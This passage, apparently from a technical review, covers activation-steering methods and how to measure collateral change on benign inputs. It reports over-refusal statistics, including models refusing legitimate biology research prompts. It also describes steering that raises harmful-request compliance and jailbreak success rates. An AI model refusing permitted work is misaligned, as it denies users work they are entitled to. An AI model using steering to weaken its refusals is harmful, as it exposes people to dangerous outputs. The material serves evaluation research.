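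Enlarging the sample helps, but it also shrinks the null space. With enough varied prompts, benign activations have at least a small component in every direction, so no eigenvalue is exactly zero. Sheng and colleagues therefore treat a chosen percentage of the smallest eigenvalues as zero. If benign activations typically vary by 0.05 along the second coordinate, ignoring that variation means steering changes them by about 0.05r. Protecting them completely would leave no direction for steering malicious ones.

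A small sample has the opposite problem, because 32 control sentences with one activation each can cover at most 32 directions out of thousands, and the method treats all the others as free to use. This may explain why AlphaSteer did less well in a toxicity experiment by Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, which used very little data. At the same limits on damage, it left more toxicity than a plain fixed vector on two of the three models. They attribute this to its many learned parameters, which make it prone to overfitting.

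### The least costly edit

AlphaSteer uses the benign activations to decide which inputs to edit. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, use similar statistics to decide the direction of the edit. Their method, COAST, fixes how closely the steered activation x must align with a target direction d, then minimises

(x − h)ᵀ S (x − h)

where S is the average of kkᵀ over the activations k of ordinary text. Multiplied out, the cost is the average of (k·(x − h))², so an edit costs more if it lies along directions that ordinary text uses heavily. Nguyen and colleagues call this quantity collateral damage, but unlike collateral change, it is measured in activations.

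Suppose there are two dimensions, and the average squared activation of ordinary text is 9 along the first and 1 along the second. The edit must raise the sum of the two coordinates by 1. Its penalty is the sum of its squared components, each weighted by the average for that dimension. The shortest edit, (0.5, 0.5), has a penalty of 9 × 0.25 + 0.25, or 2.5. The edit (0.1, 0.9) is longer, but its penalty is only 0.9. COAST solves a harder version of this problem because it also keeps the length of the activation fixed, and it finds the answer by taking small steps.

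To test the measure, the researchers steered Qwen2.5-14B at many strengths, using both COAST and fixed addition, and plotted the measure against accuracy on six short benchmarks. The correlation was stronger than −0.9 on every benchmark. However, stronger steering both raises the score on this measure and lowers accuracy, so almost any measure of the edit's size would correlate with accuracy in this test. A better test would compare edits that steer equally well but have different scores.

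The comparison with Slerp comes closer to that. Slerp rotates the activation towards the target without changing its length, and it is the best solution when all directions are penalised equally. The researchers steered four models towards answering harmful requests and averaged the results over a range of steering strengths. COAST's success rate differed from Slerp's by −0.7 to +2.1 points, and its average benchmark accuracy by −0.3 to +0.3 points. Nguyen and colleagues report accuracy up to 20 per cent higher than with fixed addition at the same success rate, but most of that advantage probably comes from preserving the activation's length, which Slerp also does.

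In its basic form, COAST brings every activation to the same final alignment with the target direction. If a soup recipe's activations don't have that alignment, COAST edits them just as it would an insult's, only along a less damaging route. The method therefore also needs a gate to leave benign inputs alone.

### Protecting attention

Steering does some of its damage by shifting the model's attention to the wrong tokens. At each token, the network's attention heads compare a query vector with a key vector for every earlier token. The resulting scores determine how much information each head takes from each token. *Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) studies steering that adds a vector r to the query, which changes the score of a token with key k by an amount proportional to r·k.

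Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the head's attention, because the softmax exponentiates the scores and rescales them to sum to 1. Steering therefore redirects attention only if r·k differs between tokens. Suppose a head gives 80 per cent of its attention to the ingredients in a recipe and 20 per cent to everything else. If steering raises the scores of everything else by 1 relative to the ingredients, the ingredients' share falls to about 60 per cent.

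Luo and colleagues found that a few tokens usually receive most of the attention. In prompts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 received 80 per cent of it. Steering often shifted attention from these tokens to the rest, and stronger steering shifted more of it.

They first tried a projection like AlphaSteer's, removing from r the directions in which the keys of ordinary prompts vary. Removing enough directions to account for just 20 per cent of that variation preserved performance on other tasks but nearly eliminated the steering toward truthfulness. The directions that steer the model were largely the ones it uses for ordinary work. AlphaSteer may have avoided this problem because malicious prompts differ from benign ones in ways that benign prompts seldom differ from one another. A target such as truthfulness applies to ordinary questions, so there may be no unused direction to steer along.

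Their solution, SKOP, protects less. It collects the differences between the keys of focus tokens and other tokens, and removes from r only the directions that strongly affect these differences. It does this only in the heads most prone to the problem. Steering can still move attention from one ingredient to another, or among the unimportant words, but it should seldom move attention from the ingredients to the unimportant words. Luo and colleagues report that SKOP kept over 95 per cent of the steering effect and cut the performance loss on other tasks to between a seventh and a fifth of what it was.

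Calibrating on 250 examples was enough to recover much of the lost performance, and examples from a single subject worked about as well as a mix. SKOP seems to depend less than the gates on having the right control set, perhaps because how a head picks out important words varies little between subjects. But it only reduces the damage on benign inputs, since confusing two important ingredients can also make a recipe wrong.

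### Affine edits

*MidSteer* (2026) looks for the best affine edit. An affine edit multiplies the activation by a matrix and then adds a constant vector. Fixed addition is the special case in which the matrix leaves the activation unchanged. The matrix lets the edit move undesired activations while keeping desired ones in place.

In one dimension, an affine edit that moves a rude activation from −4 to +4 and leaves a polite one at +4 must map every activation to +4. It therefore leaves the typical polite reply unchanged but erases the differences between mildly and extremely polite ones.

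One of the paper's image experiments tests whether an edit leaves acceptable outputs alone. The edit was meant to turn pictures of Snoopy into pictures of Mickey Mouse, so pictures generated from requests for Mickey already met the target. The table compares MidSteer with a competing method, CASteer, at the same nominal strength. The match scores measure how well a picture fits a character, and the distances measure how far each set of pictures moved from the originals.

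| Picture requested | Measure | No steering | CASteer | MidSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snoopy | Match to Mickey | 58.7 | 72.7 | 72.4 |
| Mickey | Match to Mickey | 73.1 | 61.3 | 72.4 |
| Mickey | Match to Snoopy | 56.0 | 69.6 | 54.8 |
| Pikachu | Distance | | 21.2 | 27.3 |
| SpongeBob | Distance | | 36.5 | 50.8 |
| Dog | Distance | | 48.5 | 34.4 |
| Legislator | Distance | | 23.3 | 35.2 |

CASteer and MidSteer both turned Snoopy into Mickey, but CASteer also turned Mickey into Snoopy, while MidSteer left Mickey almost as recognisable as before. But MidSteer changed the pictures of three of the four unrelated subjects more than CASteer did. These changes may have been harmless, since the pictures matched their descriptions about equally well under both methods. Still, a method can preserve outputs that already meet the target and alter unrelated ones.

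### Training the model to withstand the vector

The alternative to refining the edit is to change the model that receives it. Stickland and colleagues call their version KL-then-steer. Before deployment, they add random steering vectors to the model while it processes ordinary questions, and train it to minimise

KL( steered model ‖ original model )

averaged over vectors and prompts. This is the same idea as putting a KL penalty on benign prompts during reinforcement learning. The vectors contrast unpleasant concepts, such as crime, with neutral ones, such as tennis, and their strength and sign vary at random. In some training steps the researchers add no vector, so that the model also keeps its normal behaviour when nobody is steering it.

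The model learns to ignore the vectors on ordinary questions like those in training, but the vectors still work on prompts that look nothing like them, such as jailbreaks. If the objective were met on every prompt, the model would be immune to steering. The table shows the results on Llama-2-7B, where a larger multiplier means stronger steering towards caution.

| Steering multiplier | Original model: successful attacks, per cent | Original model: MT-Bench | Trained model: successful attacks, per cent | Trained model: MT-Bench |
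|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.3 | 6.53 | 20.4 | 6.63 |
| 0.5 | 19.3 | 6.05 | 17.7 | 6.43 |
| 0.75 | 17.6 | 4.67 | 17.6 | 5.17 |

At a multiplier of 0.5, the trained model lost only 0.2 points on MT-Bench compared with its own unsteered score, while the original model lost nearly 0.5. At 0.75, both lost more than a point, so the training reduced the damage from steering but did not eliminate it. The safety gain was also small. Training an adapter directly on examples of harmless behaviour, without any steering, reduced successful attacks to 14.3 per cent and lowered the MT-Bench score by 0.1 points.

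The protection also held when the researchers steered the same trained model to stop agreeing with users' wrong answers. It agreed less often and answered more questions correctly than the original model steered at the same strength.

The method depends on ordinary prompts being easy to distinguish from the ones that need steering. A novelist's question about a poisoning may look more like an attack than like anything in the training set, and the model would then respond to the vector at full strength. One of the main advantages of activation steering is that switching it off restores the original model exactly, but this method loses that advantage because its training changes the weights.

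### Replacing the steered layer

*STR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) retrains a smaller part of the model. Its method, supervised transcoder replacement, swaps one block of the network for a transcoder, a much wider block in which only a few units are active at a time. Ordinary blocks often use the same units for several unrelated features, so an edit aimed at one feature disturbs the others. Because a transcoder has more units, it can use different ones for different features.

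The researchers train the transcoder with an auxiliary steering vector and three equally weighted objectives. With the vector on, the model should show the target behaviour, and its replies to protected prompts should match the original model's. With the vector off, the model should match the original on target prompts, protected prompts and general text. The researchers then discard the auxiliary vector, freeze the transcoder and use any standard method to find a new vector inside it.

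In their experiments, the researchers steered the model towards accepting correction, measured by the probability it gave to the answer that expressed this willingness. They sought to preserve its refusal of harmful requests, which ordinary steering had weakened considerably. The table shows results for a standard difference-of-averages vector on three sets of harmful requests not used in training.

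| Harmful requests answered / target preference, per cent | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no steering | 11.4 / 77.1 | 17.2 / 76.7 | 10.9 / 73.2 |
| Original, steered | 45.9 / 80.3 | 25.8 / 83.2 | 32.8 / 81.5 |
| Replacement, no steering | 10.9 / 78.5 | 16.3 / 79.3 | 11.1 / 78.2 |
| Replacement, steered | 14.5 / 79.5 | 14.4 / 82.2 | 12.3 / 84.1 |

The replacement removed most of the side effect on both Gemma models and all of it on Llama, and the steered models still moved towards the target. The benefit was smaller for OPIUM, a steering method that already has a protection objective. On Llama, OPIUM barely increased harmful answers even without the replacement, and the replacement made no clear difference.

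But the replacement changes the model's behavior even when steering is off. On Gemma-3-12B, installing it without a steering vector raised the target preference by five points. Across the three models, about half of the total gain came from the replacement itself.

The protection is also narrower than it appears from the three objectives. When steering is on, the training preserves only replies to harmful requests. It preserves general text only when steering is off, so it doesn't prevent the vector from changing replies to harmless requests, such as one for a soup recipe. The experiments didn't measure whether the vector changes them.

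## How to measure collateral change on benign inputs

On a benign input the necessary change is zero, so any difference between the steered model and the base model is collateral. Two things complicate the comparison. The base model often differs from itself between runs, and changes in opposite directions cancel out in most of the scores that developers publish. A sound procedure has five steps:

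1. Fix the test of acceptability before running anything.
2. Choose benign prompts of three kinds: ordinary traffic, prompts near the boundary of the target, and unrelated tasks.
3. Compare the base model with itself to find the noise floor, meaning the difference between two runs of the same unmodified model.
4. Apply the method at several strengths, including zero.
5. Compare methods at strengths that give them the same success rate on prompts that need steering.

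### Fixing the test and choosing the prompts

The test includes every step between the model's text and the final score. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, scored one unmodified model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and changed only the rule for extracting the final answer. Accuracy went from 23 to 57 per cent on identical outputs. This difference was larger than any effect of compression in the study.

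The test also has to specify how to score answers when a filter routes a request to another model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis accepted the substitute's answers on roughly 8 per cent of tasks when it scored Claude Fable 5. That is reasonable for judging a product, but a measure of collateral change should count a substituted answer as changed even when it is correct, because the base model didn't write it.

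Developers should confirm that each prompt is benign by sampling many replies from the base model. The base model answers the parcel complaint politely nine times in ten, so a sample of ten replies will be entirely polite 35 per cent of the time, and the complaint will wrongly pass as benign. A hundred polite replies in a row would put the failure rate below about 3 per cent.

Ordinary traffic shows how often users will encounter a change, but it contains few prompts near the boundary, such as the question about a realistic prop knife. Unrelated tasks catch failures that nobody thought to look for, such as conditional activation steering's score of zero on maths problems. It is best to report results for the three kinds of prompt separately. If a method changes 20 of 100 chemistry answers and 10 of 9,900 others, the overall rate is 0.3 per cent, but the rate is 20 per cent for chemistry and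 about 0.1 per cent for the rest.

### The noise floor

A model often gives different replies to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where it picks the most probable token every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) reports asking a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

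The cause is rounding, because computers store numbers with limited precision and adding them in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order of the additions, so one user's reply can depend on how many other people are using the service. The error matters when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case where "know" led "have" by 49.75 to 43.91 per cent in one run, but "have" led by 0.01 percentage points in another. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that such variation is largest for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, and negligible near 0 or 1.

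In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) measured the noise floor on 25,282 benchmark questions. They compared an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with reruns of itself and with compressed versions, which store numbers in fewer bits to save memory and time.

| Version of the model | Accuracy, per cent | Answers that changed between right and wrong, per cent |
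|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.43 | |
| Same command, run again | 42.45 | 1.3 |
| One GPU instead of eight | 42.45 | 2.4 |
| Different type of GPU | 42.58 | 2.7 |
| Different serving software | 42.51 | 2.8 |
| 8-bit weights and activations | 42.48 | 8.7 |
| 8-bit attention | 41.65 | 9.0 |
| 4-bit weights | 40.70 | 12.6 |

If 3 per cent of these answers differ under a steering method, the method might therefore have done almost nothing. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), a study of how the presentation of a prompt affects answers, accounts for this by running each question once as a baseline, once as an unchanged repeat and once with the change under test. It takes the rate at which answers to the changed version differ from the baseline and subtracts the rate at which the repeat's answers do. The result is an estimate for the whole set of questions and can't show which individual answers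 the change affected.

The noise floor is much higher for models that reason at length, because one early difference can change everything after it. Yuan and colleagues ran a small reasoning model on a mathematics competition under twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, and its reply length varied by about 9,000 tokens. With 32-bit arithmetic instead of 16-bit, both figures fell to zero.

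Researchers can also remove the variation by making the calculation independent of batch size. With that fix, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test, the fix increased generation time from 26 to 42 seconds, a slowdown that may be too great for a live service but is acceptable for a one-off measurement.

### Changes that cancel out

Suppose steering a model turns 80 right answers wrong and 75 wrong answers right on a set of 1,000 benign questions. Accuracy falls by 0.5 points, which most researchers would call negligible, even though 155 answers have changed.

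Most of the evidence on such answer flips comes from compressed models, and it carries over well to steering because compression has no target behaviour, so every change it makes is collateral. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) introduced the measure. Across six compression schemes and seven benchmarks, accuracy changed by at most 2 points, while up to 13.6 per cent of answers flipped. This count excludes changes from one wrong option to another, which would raise the total by 20 to 40 per cent on multiple-choice tests.

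Gains and losses nearly balance, even though a disturbed answer has more ways to be wrong than right. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the difference in probability between the model's top two options. On MMLU, their 70-billion-parameter Llama model had an average margin of 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so its wrong answers change more easily. One 4-bit scheme changed 13.2 per cent of the wrong answers but only 5.0 per cent of the right ones, and at least a third of the changed wrong answers tend to become correct.

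Singh collected 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original, each on one task. The median share of answers that flipped was 12 per cent, over five times the median change in accuracy. In 145 comparisons the two accuracies were identical, but in 128 of these the two models got different questions right. Across all 145, the median share of flipped answers was 7.2 per cent. In the most extreme case, a task with 198 questions, 17 per cent of answers went from right to wrong and another 17 per cent from wrong to right.

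Kübler and colleagues object to judging models by flips. In their results, 8-bit attention and 8-bit weights flip almost the same share of answers, but only 8-bit attention makes the model measurably worse. They recommend using McNemar's test to check whether losses make up more than half of the flips. The test excludes every question on which the two models agree. In the example above, 80 of the 155 flips are losses, and chance alone would produce at least that many about 37 per cent of the time.

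McNemar's test is the right test for detecting a loss of quality, but not for deciding whether a method left outputs alone, because losses and gains offset each other. With 80 losses and 75 gains, the test gives almost no evidence of a net change in quality, even though 155 outputs flipped. Both 8-bit versions failed to leave outputs alone, with three to seven times as many flips as the reruns.

Perplexity hides changes in the same way, because it depends only on the average log-probability a model gives the tokens of a fixed text. If steering doubles the probability of one token and halves that of another, perplexity stays the same. Dutta and colleagues found that errors from model compression looked like symmetric noise of this kind, so they recommend reporting KL divergence alongside perplexity.

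### Comparing next-token probabilities

The most sensitive measure directly compares the probabilities from the base and steered models. The base model first generates replies to the benign prompts. The developer then runs both models on each reply and records their next-token probabilities at every position. Because both models receive the same preceding text, an early difference in their predictions doesn't distort later comparisons.

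Almeida Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, calculates three quantities this way and averages each over all positions:

- the KL divergence KL(p‖q), where p is the base model and q the changed one;
- the total variation, ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|, which is the amount of probability that moved;
- the flip rate, the share of positions at which the most probable token changed.

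This divergence, KL(p‖q), is the reverse of the KL(q‖p) used for the necessary change, so it penalises steering more heavily for making the base model's usual replies rare. To estimate KL(q‖p), the developer samples replies from the steered model instead. These samples also reveal content that the base model rarely produces but steering has made common, such as a digression.

Total variation is the easiest measure to interpret. In 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 models, the flip rate was typically 1.05 times the total variation, so a total variation of 0.02 meant that about 2 per cent of top choices changed. KL divergence doesn't convert to a flip rate as consistently. Doubling a small disturbance roughly doubles the flips but quadruples the divergence, and the conversion between them varied fourfold across models and texts. When Almeida Felicio compared pairs of compressed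 models measured on different models and texts, the one with the lower KL divergence had changed more decisions in 11 per cent of cases, compared with 1 per cent for total variation.

Steering may not follow the same rule. Compression raises the margin between the top two tokens about as often as it lowers it, and the argument for a ratio near one assumes a similar balance. A steering vector consistently pushes the model towards certain words, so a developer should count the flips instead of inferring them.

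An average over tokens can also hide a large change at a few tokens. A divergence of 0.5 nats at one token in 500 gives the same average as 0.001 nats at every token, but that one token could be a digit in a recipe's oven temperature. Checking the highest values as well as the mean can reveal such changes.

None of these measures works directly on an output filter, because a filter doesn't change the next-token probabilities. The developer can instead count the benign drafts that the filter replaces.

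### Comparing finished replies

Checking whether two replies match word for word is simple, and it is a strict test at temperature zero with a low noise floor, but it exaggerates how much has changed. If each token has an independent 1 per cent chance of changing, 87 per cent of 200-token replies will differ somewhere. The test also counts a synonym the same as a reversal of meaning.

When the model samples its replies, text agreement can completely miss a change in their probabilities. In the soup recipe example, the base model had two equally likely replies, and a graded reward shifted their probabilities to 88 and 12 per cent. Two runs of the base model agree half the time. A base reply and a steered reply also agree half the time, since 0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.5. The measured agreement is therefore unchanged, despite a divergence of 0.33 nats.

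One remedy is to give both models the same random numbers. The base model then agrees with itself every time, apart from rounding, and 38 per cent of the recipes change. A two-sample test is the alternative when the developer can't control the random numbers. It draws many replies from each model and checks whether both sets could have come from one distribution. A common statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy, is

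(agreement within the base replies) + (agreement within the steered replies) − 2 × (agreement between the two sets)

The steered recipes agree with one another 79 per cent of the time, so the statistic is 0.50 + 0.79 − 1.00, or 0.29. It would average zero if the two distributions were identical. To test whether 0.29 could be due to chance, the developer shuffles the replies between the two sets many times and checks how often the statistic is at least as high.

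Long replies almost never match exactly, so *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. With 25 prompts and ten replies to each, the test typically detected compressed or watermarked models 77 per cent of the time. It also flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models as differing from the published weights.

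In one experiment, they fine-tuned a Llama model on 1,000 examples of computer code, then tested whether its continuations of Wikipedia articles in five languages had changed. After 42 training steps, the test detected a change more than half the time. Training on code had altered the model's behaviour on unrelated, benign inputs, as expected when both tasks use the same weights.

A two-sample test can show that outputs changed, but not whether the change matters. It can also raise false alarms. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the measured distance between two copies of the same model can be quite large even at a reputable provider. The base model's replies should therefore come from several servers and times of day, so that shuffling reflects this ordinary variation. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) describes a more forgiving test,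 which scores each reply for a behaviour such as toxicity and raises an alarm only when the two sets of scores differ by more than a tolerance chosen in advance.

### Judged behaviour scores

A language model judge can rate qualities that no exact test captures, such as warmth or thoroughness. Its ratings aren't affected by harmless rewording, but it can also miss a wrong digit.

The rating scale limits how small a change the judge can detect. Ong and colleagues built their cross-effect matrix from judged scores, and they estimate that their design could detect changes of 0.10 to 0.12 points on a four-point scale, so smaller effects may exist that they didn't find. They also rebuilt the matrix from each half of the prompts, and the results correlated at 0.73 to 0.86, so individual entries are less certain than the overall pattern.

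Averaging over many replies reduces the judge's random errors but not its biases. If steering makes replies longer and the judge scores longer replies higher, every score rises. Ong and colleagues found that reply length could account for up to 19 per cent of their measured effects. A second judge is only a partial check, because two language models can share a bias. In the same study, the two automated judges' scores had a correlation of 0.93 with each other but agreed much less well with the human rater's.

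Some precautions take little effort. The developer should hide from the judge which model wrote each reply and, in side-by-side comparisons, show each pair in both orders. The developer should also use one fixed version of the judge throughout, and measure its noise floor by having it compare base replies with each other. A few hundred human ratings, concentrated on the behaviours that matter most, are more useful than a third automated judge.

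### Needless refusals

*XSTest* (2023) introduced the standard test set for needless refusals, with 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones with similar wording. Without the unsafe prompts, a model that answered everything would get a perfect score. The paper's results suggested that models refuse safe questions because they react too strongly to certain words. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), adding a safety prompt to a base model raised its refusals of the unsafe prompts from 59.0 to 78.5 per cent, but also raised its refusals of the safe ones from 13.2 to 24.0 per cent.

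Current models rarely refuse XSTest prompts. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) measured needless refusal rates of 0.4 to 2.8 per cent on XSTest, compared with 15.2 to 45.2 per cent on FalseReject, a newer and harder set. XSTest is still useful for measuring collateral change, because a prompt counts as benign here only if the base model answers it. But prompts that a model answers easily may be too far from the refusal boundary to reveal a mild push towards refusal. FalseReject is more sensitive, provided the developer first removes the prompts that the base model already refuses.

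Which models appear to refuse too much also depends on the test set. *SSP-Bench* (2026) generates fresh test prompts and compares the resulting ranking of models with those from fixed sets. Its ranking was fairly similar to the one from OR-Bench, another set of harmless prompts that sound harmful (correlation 0.60), but not to the one from XSTest (−0.16).

General prompt sets can miss specialist users entirely. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested many models on the same biology research prompts and found outright refusal rates from 0.6 to 94.9 per cent. Three models refused more than half of the prompts written to be plainly legitimate. Counting partial answers as refusals raised the average rate by 15.8 percentage points, so the definition of refusal matters nearly as much as the prompts. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) gives partial refusals their own category in a set of 580 single prompts and adds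 a companion set of longer conversations.

A refusal rate may also combine several mechanisms. On the hardest part of OR-Bench, Claude Opus 5 refused 6.2 per cent of prompts, and a separate classifier blocked another 17.4 per cent before the model could finish. Anyone measuring a change to the model itself has to count the two separately, or the classifier's blocks will obscure the effect.

### Several strengths, one success rate

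At strength zero, the steered model should give the same results as the base model, to within the noise floor. If it doesn't, installing the method has changed the model, as replacing a steered layer with a transcoder did. For activation steering, a random vector of the same length as the steering vector is a useful second control, because it separates the effect of the chosen direction from the effect of disturbing the network in any direction.

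Testing each method at strengths other than its recommended setting shows how collateral change grows with the success rate. Suppose that at its recommended setting method A reaches a success rate of 90 per cent and changes 2 per cent of benign replies, while method B reaches 97 per cent and changes 5 per cent. If A has to change 9 per cent of benign replies to reach 97 per cent, B is the better choice for a developer who needs that rate, even though A changes fewer benign replies at the recommended settings. When no tested strength gives exactly the required rate, the developer can interpolate between the two nearest. A method that never reaches the required rate doesn't belong in the comparison, even if it changes few benign replies.

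### Supporting a claim of "no change"

A small test can miss a real difference, so failing to find one doesn't show that there is none. In an equivalence test, the developer first states a margin, the largest acceptable difference, and then has to show that the true difference is smaller. In the usual version, called two one-sided tests, the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference must lie entirely inside the margin.

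The model with 80 losses and 75 gains fails such a test at a margin of 2 points. Its interval for the change in accuracy runs from about −2.5 to +1.5 points. Singh gives a formula for the number of questions needed for an 80 per cent chance of passing when the true difference is zero:

n = 6.18 · d / m²

Here d is the share of answers that flip and m is the margin, both as fractions. With d = 0.155 and m = 0.02, n is about 2,400. Halving the margin quadruples n. Question difficulty doesn't enter the formula, so testing a typical compressed model takes 2,164 questions on MMLU but only 749 on GPQA, which is harder but produces fewer flips.

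Published claims rarely meet this standard. Singh examined 16 claims, from papers, model cards and software documentation, that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. None had set a numerical margin in advance. A margin chosen afterwards can't test equivalence, because some margin always fits the data. *PRISM* (2026), a study of activation steering in models that use tools, labels its equivalence result exploratory because the researchers chose the 7-point margin after seeing the outcomes. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) similarly presents margins derived from the data as ruling out larger effects, not as proof of equivalence. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) set its margin at 5 points beforehand and also reported results for 3 and 7, so readers can apply a stricter or looser margin.

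Accuracy can stay within a set margin even when replies change, because answers that become wrong can be offset by others that become right. A developer who says that a method leaves replies to benign inputs untouched should therefore set a margin on the share of replies that change.

A test that finds no changes can only put an upper limit on how often a method alters benign outputs. If the method changed a share r of all replies, the chance of seeing no changes in 3,000 independent prompts would be (1 − r)³⁰⁰⁰. This drops to 5 per cent when r is about 0.1 per cent, so at 95 per cent confidence the test only rules out rates above about one in a thousand. A service with a million benign requests a day could still be altering 1,000 of them. The limit is also higher if the prompts aren't independent. Three thousand prompts made by filling in 100 templates may be little more informative than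 100 independent prompts, for which the limit is about 3 per cent.

The noise floor weakens the claim further. Suppose 60 of 3,000 replies change when the base model runs again, and 60 others change under steering. The estimated excess is zero, but the true excess could be as high as 0.6 percentage points, six times the limit with no noise. This is a strong reason to use deterministic inference during testing, even if it adds overhead.

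### Control sets used twice

Many methods learn from examples of what to leave alone. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, for instance, train their gate to separate undesired examples from a control set. Testing the gate on that control set would show only that the training worked.

Choosing settings on a control set also biases the result, even without any training on it. Suppose a developer tries 20 settings on 100 benign prompts, and each setting's true rate of changed replies is 5 per cent. If the settings' errors are independent, there is a better than even chance that at least one setting will change no more than one reply in the test, and the developer will pick that setting. Using separate prompts to build the method, choose its strength and make the final measurement avoids this bias, provided the final measurement is run only once.

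Measuring collateral change also requires benign prompts from a source that was not used to develop the steering method. Goyal and Daumé built steering vectors to reduce needless refusals, using prompts from PHTest. With a vector trained on example answers, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 88 per cent of new PHTest prompts, up from 84. But on OR-Bench, which had played no part in the design, the share of benign prompts it answered fell from 43 to 22 per cent.

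The same happened with the behaviour they wanted to protect. They included refusals of harmful requests among the examples for a difference-of-averages vector, and the Llama model's safety score on similar requests fell only from 97 to 93 per cent. When they put a jailbreak in front of those requests, the score fell from 55 to 27 per cent. At least one of the final test sets should therefore come from people who did not help design the method, and it should include deliberately difficult prompts.

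## Whether smaller changes preserve capabilities better

The argument for minimal change assumes that a method that changes the model less preserves more of its other abilities. We can calculate how much avoidable change each family of methods causes at a given success rate, but only experiments can show whether that change does harm.

### The four families on one example

This example uses the poem again, with a base success rate of 80 per cent that each method raises to 95 per cent. The necessary change is 0.094 nats for every method. The scores and error rates below are invented, so the results illustrate how collateral change arises but don't rank real systems.

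- The pass/fail reward gives 1 to every polite reply and 0 to the insult, with a KL coefficient of 0.64.
- The graded reward gives 1.0 to the compliment, 0.8 to both criticisms and 0 to the insult, with a coefficient of 0.60.
- Guidance multiplies each reply's probability by a classifier's estimate that it is polite, which is 1.0 for the compliment, 0.8 for both criticisms and 0.195 for the insult.
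- The filter catches 80 per cent of insults, wrongly flags 20 per cent of drafts that say the second verse drags, and draws again after every flag.
- The blocking filter has the same false-positive rate and catches 75 per cent of insults, but it sends a stock refusal that the base model gives once in a million replies.
- A fixed logit shift stands in for activation steering. It adds 0.89 times a politeness score to each reply's logit. The scores are 1 for the compliment, 0.5 for "Try a shorter last line", 0 for "The second verse drags" and −1 for the insult.

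| Method | Compliment, per cent | Criticism, per cent | Insult, per cent | Collateral change, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail reward, at its optimum | 59.4 | 35.6 | 5 | 0 |
| Filter that draws again | 62.5 | 32.5 | 5 | 0.004 |
| Guidance with an imperfect classifier | 64.2 | 30.8 | 5 | 0.005 |
| Graded reward, at its optimum | 66.5 | 28.5 | 5 | 0.012 |
| Fixed logit shift | 73.4 | 21.6 | 5 | 0.053 |
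| Filter that blocks (19 per cent refusals) | 50.0 | 26.0 | 5 | 2.11 |

The order depends heavily on the scores. If the reward model gave the two criticisms 0.4 instead of 0.8, the graded reward would cause 0.10 nats of collateral change, about twice as much as the fixed shift. A shift that gave all three polite replies the same score would cause no collateral change. On a single prompt, the shift and the graded reward have the same formula, which multiplies each reply's probability by the exponential of a score. The blocking filter comes last by a wide margin because the base model so rarely produces the filter's refusal.

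The families differ more clearly on prompts that need no steering. The pass/fail optimum doesn't change the soup recipe, and the first filter changes it only after a false positive. If two equally likely recipes have rewards of 1.0 and 0.8, the graded reward changes their probabilities to 58 and 42 per cent, a divergence of 0.014 nats. The fixed shift acts at every token, so if the recipe contains a hundred choices like the one between "chop" and "slice", each with a score gap of 0.4, the divergence is about 1.5 nats.

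### What researchers have compared at equal effect

Most experiments that compare methods at equal success rates stay within one family of methods. None of the studies described so far matches success rates when comparing activation steering with reinforcement learning, guidance, or filtering, or when comparing reinforcement learning with filtering. Such experiments may exist, but the ranking in the table above is not based on any for these four pairs.

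Partial evidence for the other two pairs comes from grammar-constrained generation, where every output is valid whichever method enforces the grammar. Parys and colleagues found that their form of rejection sampling produced more accurate database queries than token masking. *GrammarRL* found that reinforcement learning under a mask matched or beat sampling corrections on two of three tasks. Both measured accuracy on the constrained task, so they don't show how the methods affected performance on unrelated prompts.

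Stickland and colleagues come closest to comparing training with activation steering. An adapter they trained on examples of harmless behaviour stopped more attacks than steering did, with a smaller drop in performance on ordinary questions. Because the adapter did better on both measures, the result holds even though the two methods stopped different shares of attacks. But they trained the adapter by imitation, not reinforcement learning, and tested it on one model.

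The most thorough matched experiments compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate fixed example answers. These experiments still test whether smaller changes preserve capabilities better, because the two kinds of training can reach the same success rate while diverging from the original model by very different amounts.

### RL's Razor

Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on three new tasks (mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use). They also trained a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model to pick up a can in a simulator. To measure forgetting, they tested the language model on six unrelated benchmarks covering common sense, factual knowledge, instruction-following and coding, and had the robot open and close drawers. For reinforcement learning, they used a pass/fail reward and no KL penalty.

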